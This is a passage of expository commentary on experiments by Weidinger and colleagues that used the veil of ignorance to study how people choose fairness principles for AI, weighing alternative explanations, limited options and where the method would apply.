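The large studies are good evidence that the veil changed people's choices when the principles came with a description. In study 5, participants saw only charts of the results, and the effect was no longer clear. A phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may prompt people to think about fairness, or the sample may have been too small to detect a weaker effect. Either way, a developer who uses this method should test the wording.

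After the harvest, participants received a new field and chose again. Among those in study 2 who had first chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil did so again when it was against their interest, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people will stand by choices made behind the veil. But many of those who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst off only because it benefited them, then switched when they got a better field. The difference could therefore arise even if the veil didn't strengthen anyone's principles.

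The veil removes self-interest from a choice and seems to make people consider fairness more. In study 2, people behind the veil had 2.3 times the odds of mentioning fairness when they explained their choice. In study 1, explanations that mentioned fairness predicted choices behind the veil far better than attitudes to risk did, though people gave them afterwards and may have been justifying their choices. The method is therefore unsuitable for producing labels that measure benefit alone, and better suited to choosing the rule or weight that a later stage will apply.

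Even for that purpose, the experiment offered too few options. Someone who would subtract 0.15 for each unit of gap had to choose between helping the worst off and ignoring distribution. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing principles that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total, as well as principles of equal benefit. Developers would also need to try the method outside the United Kingdom, where the researchers recruited participants for the first four studies.

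The veil of ignorance would change little for raters who compare plans for strangers, because they have no position of their own in those plans. It would matter more for users who rate advice about their own disputes, but it would be hard to apply, because a user who has just described a dispute already knows which side they are on.
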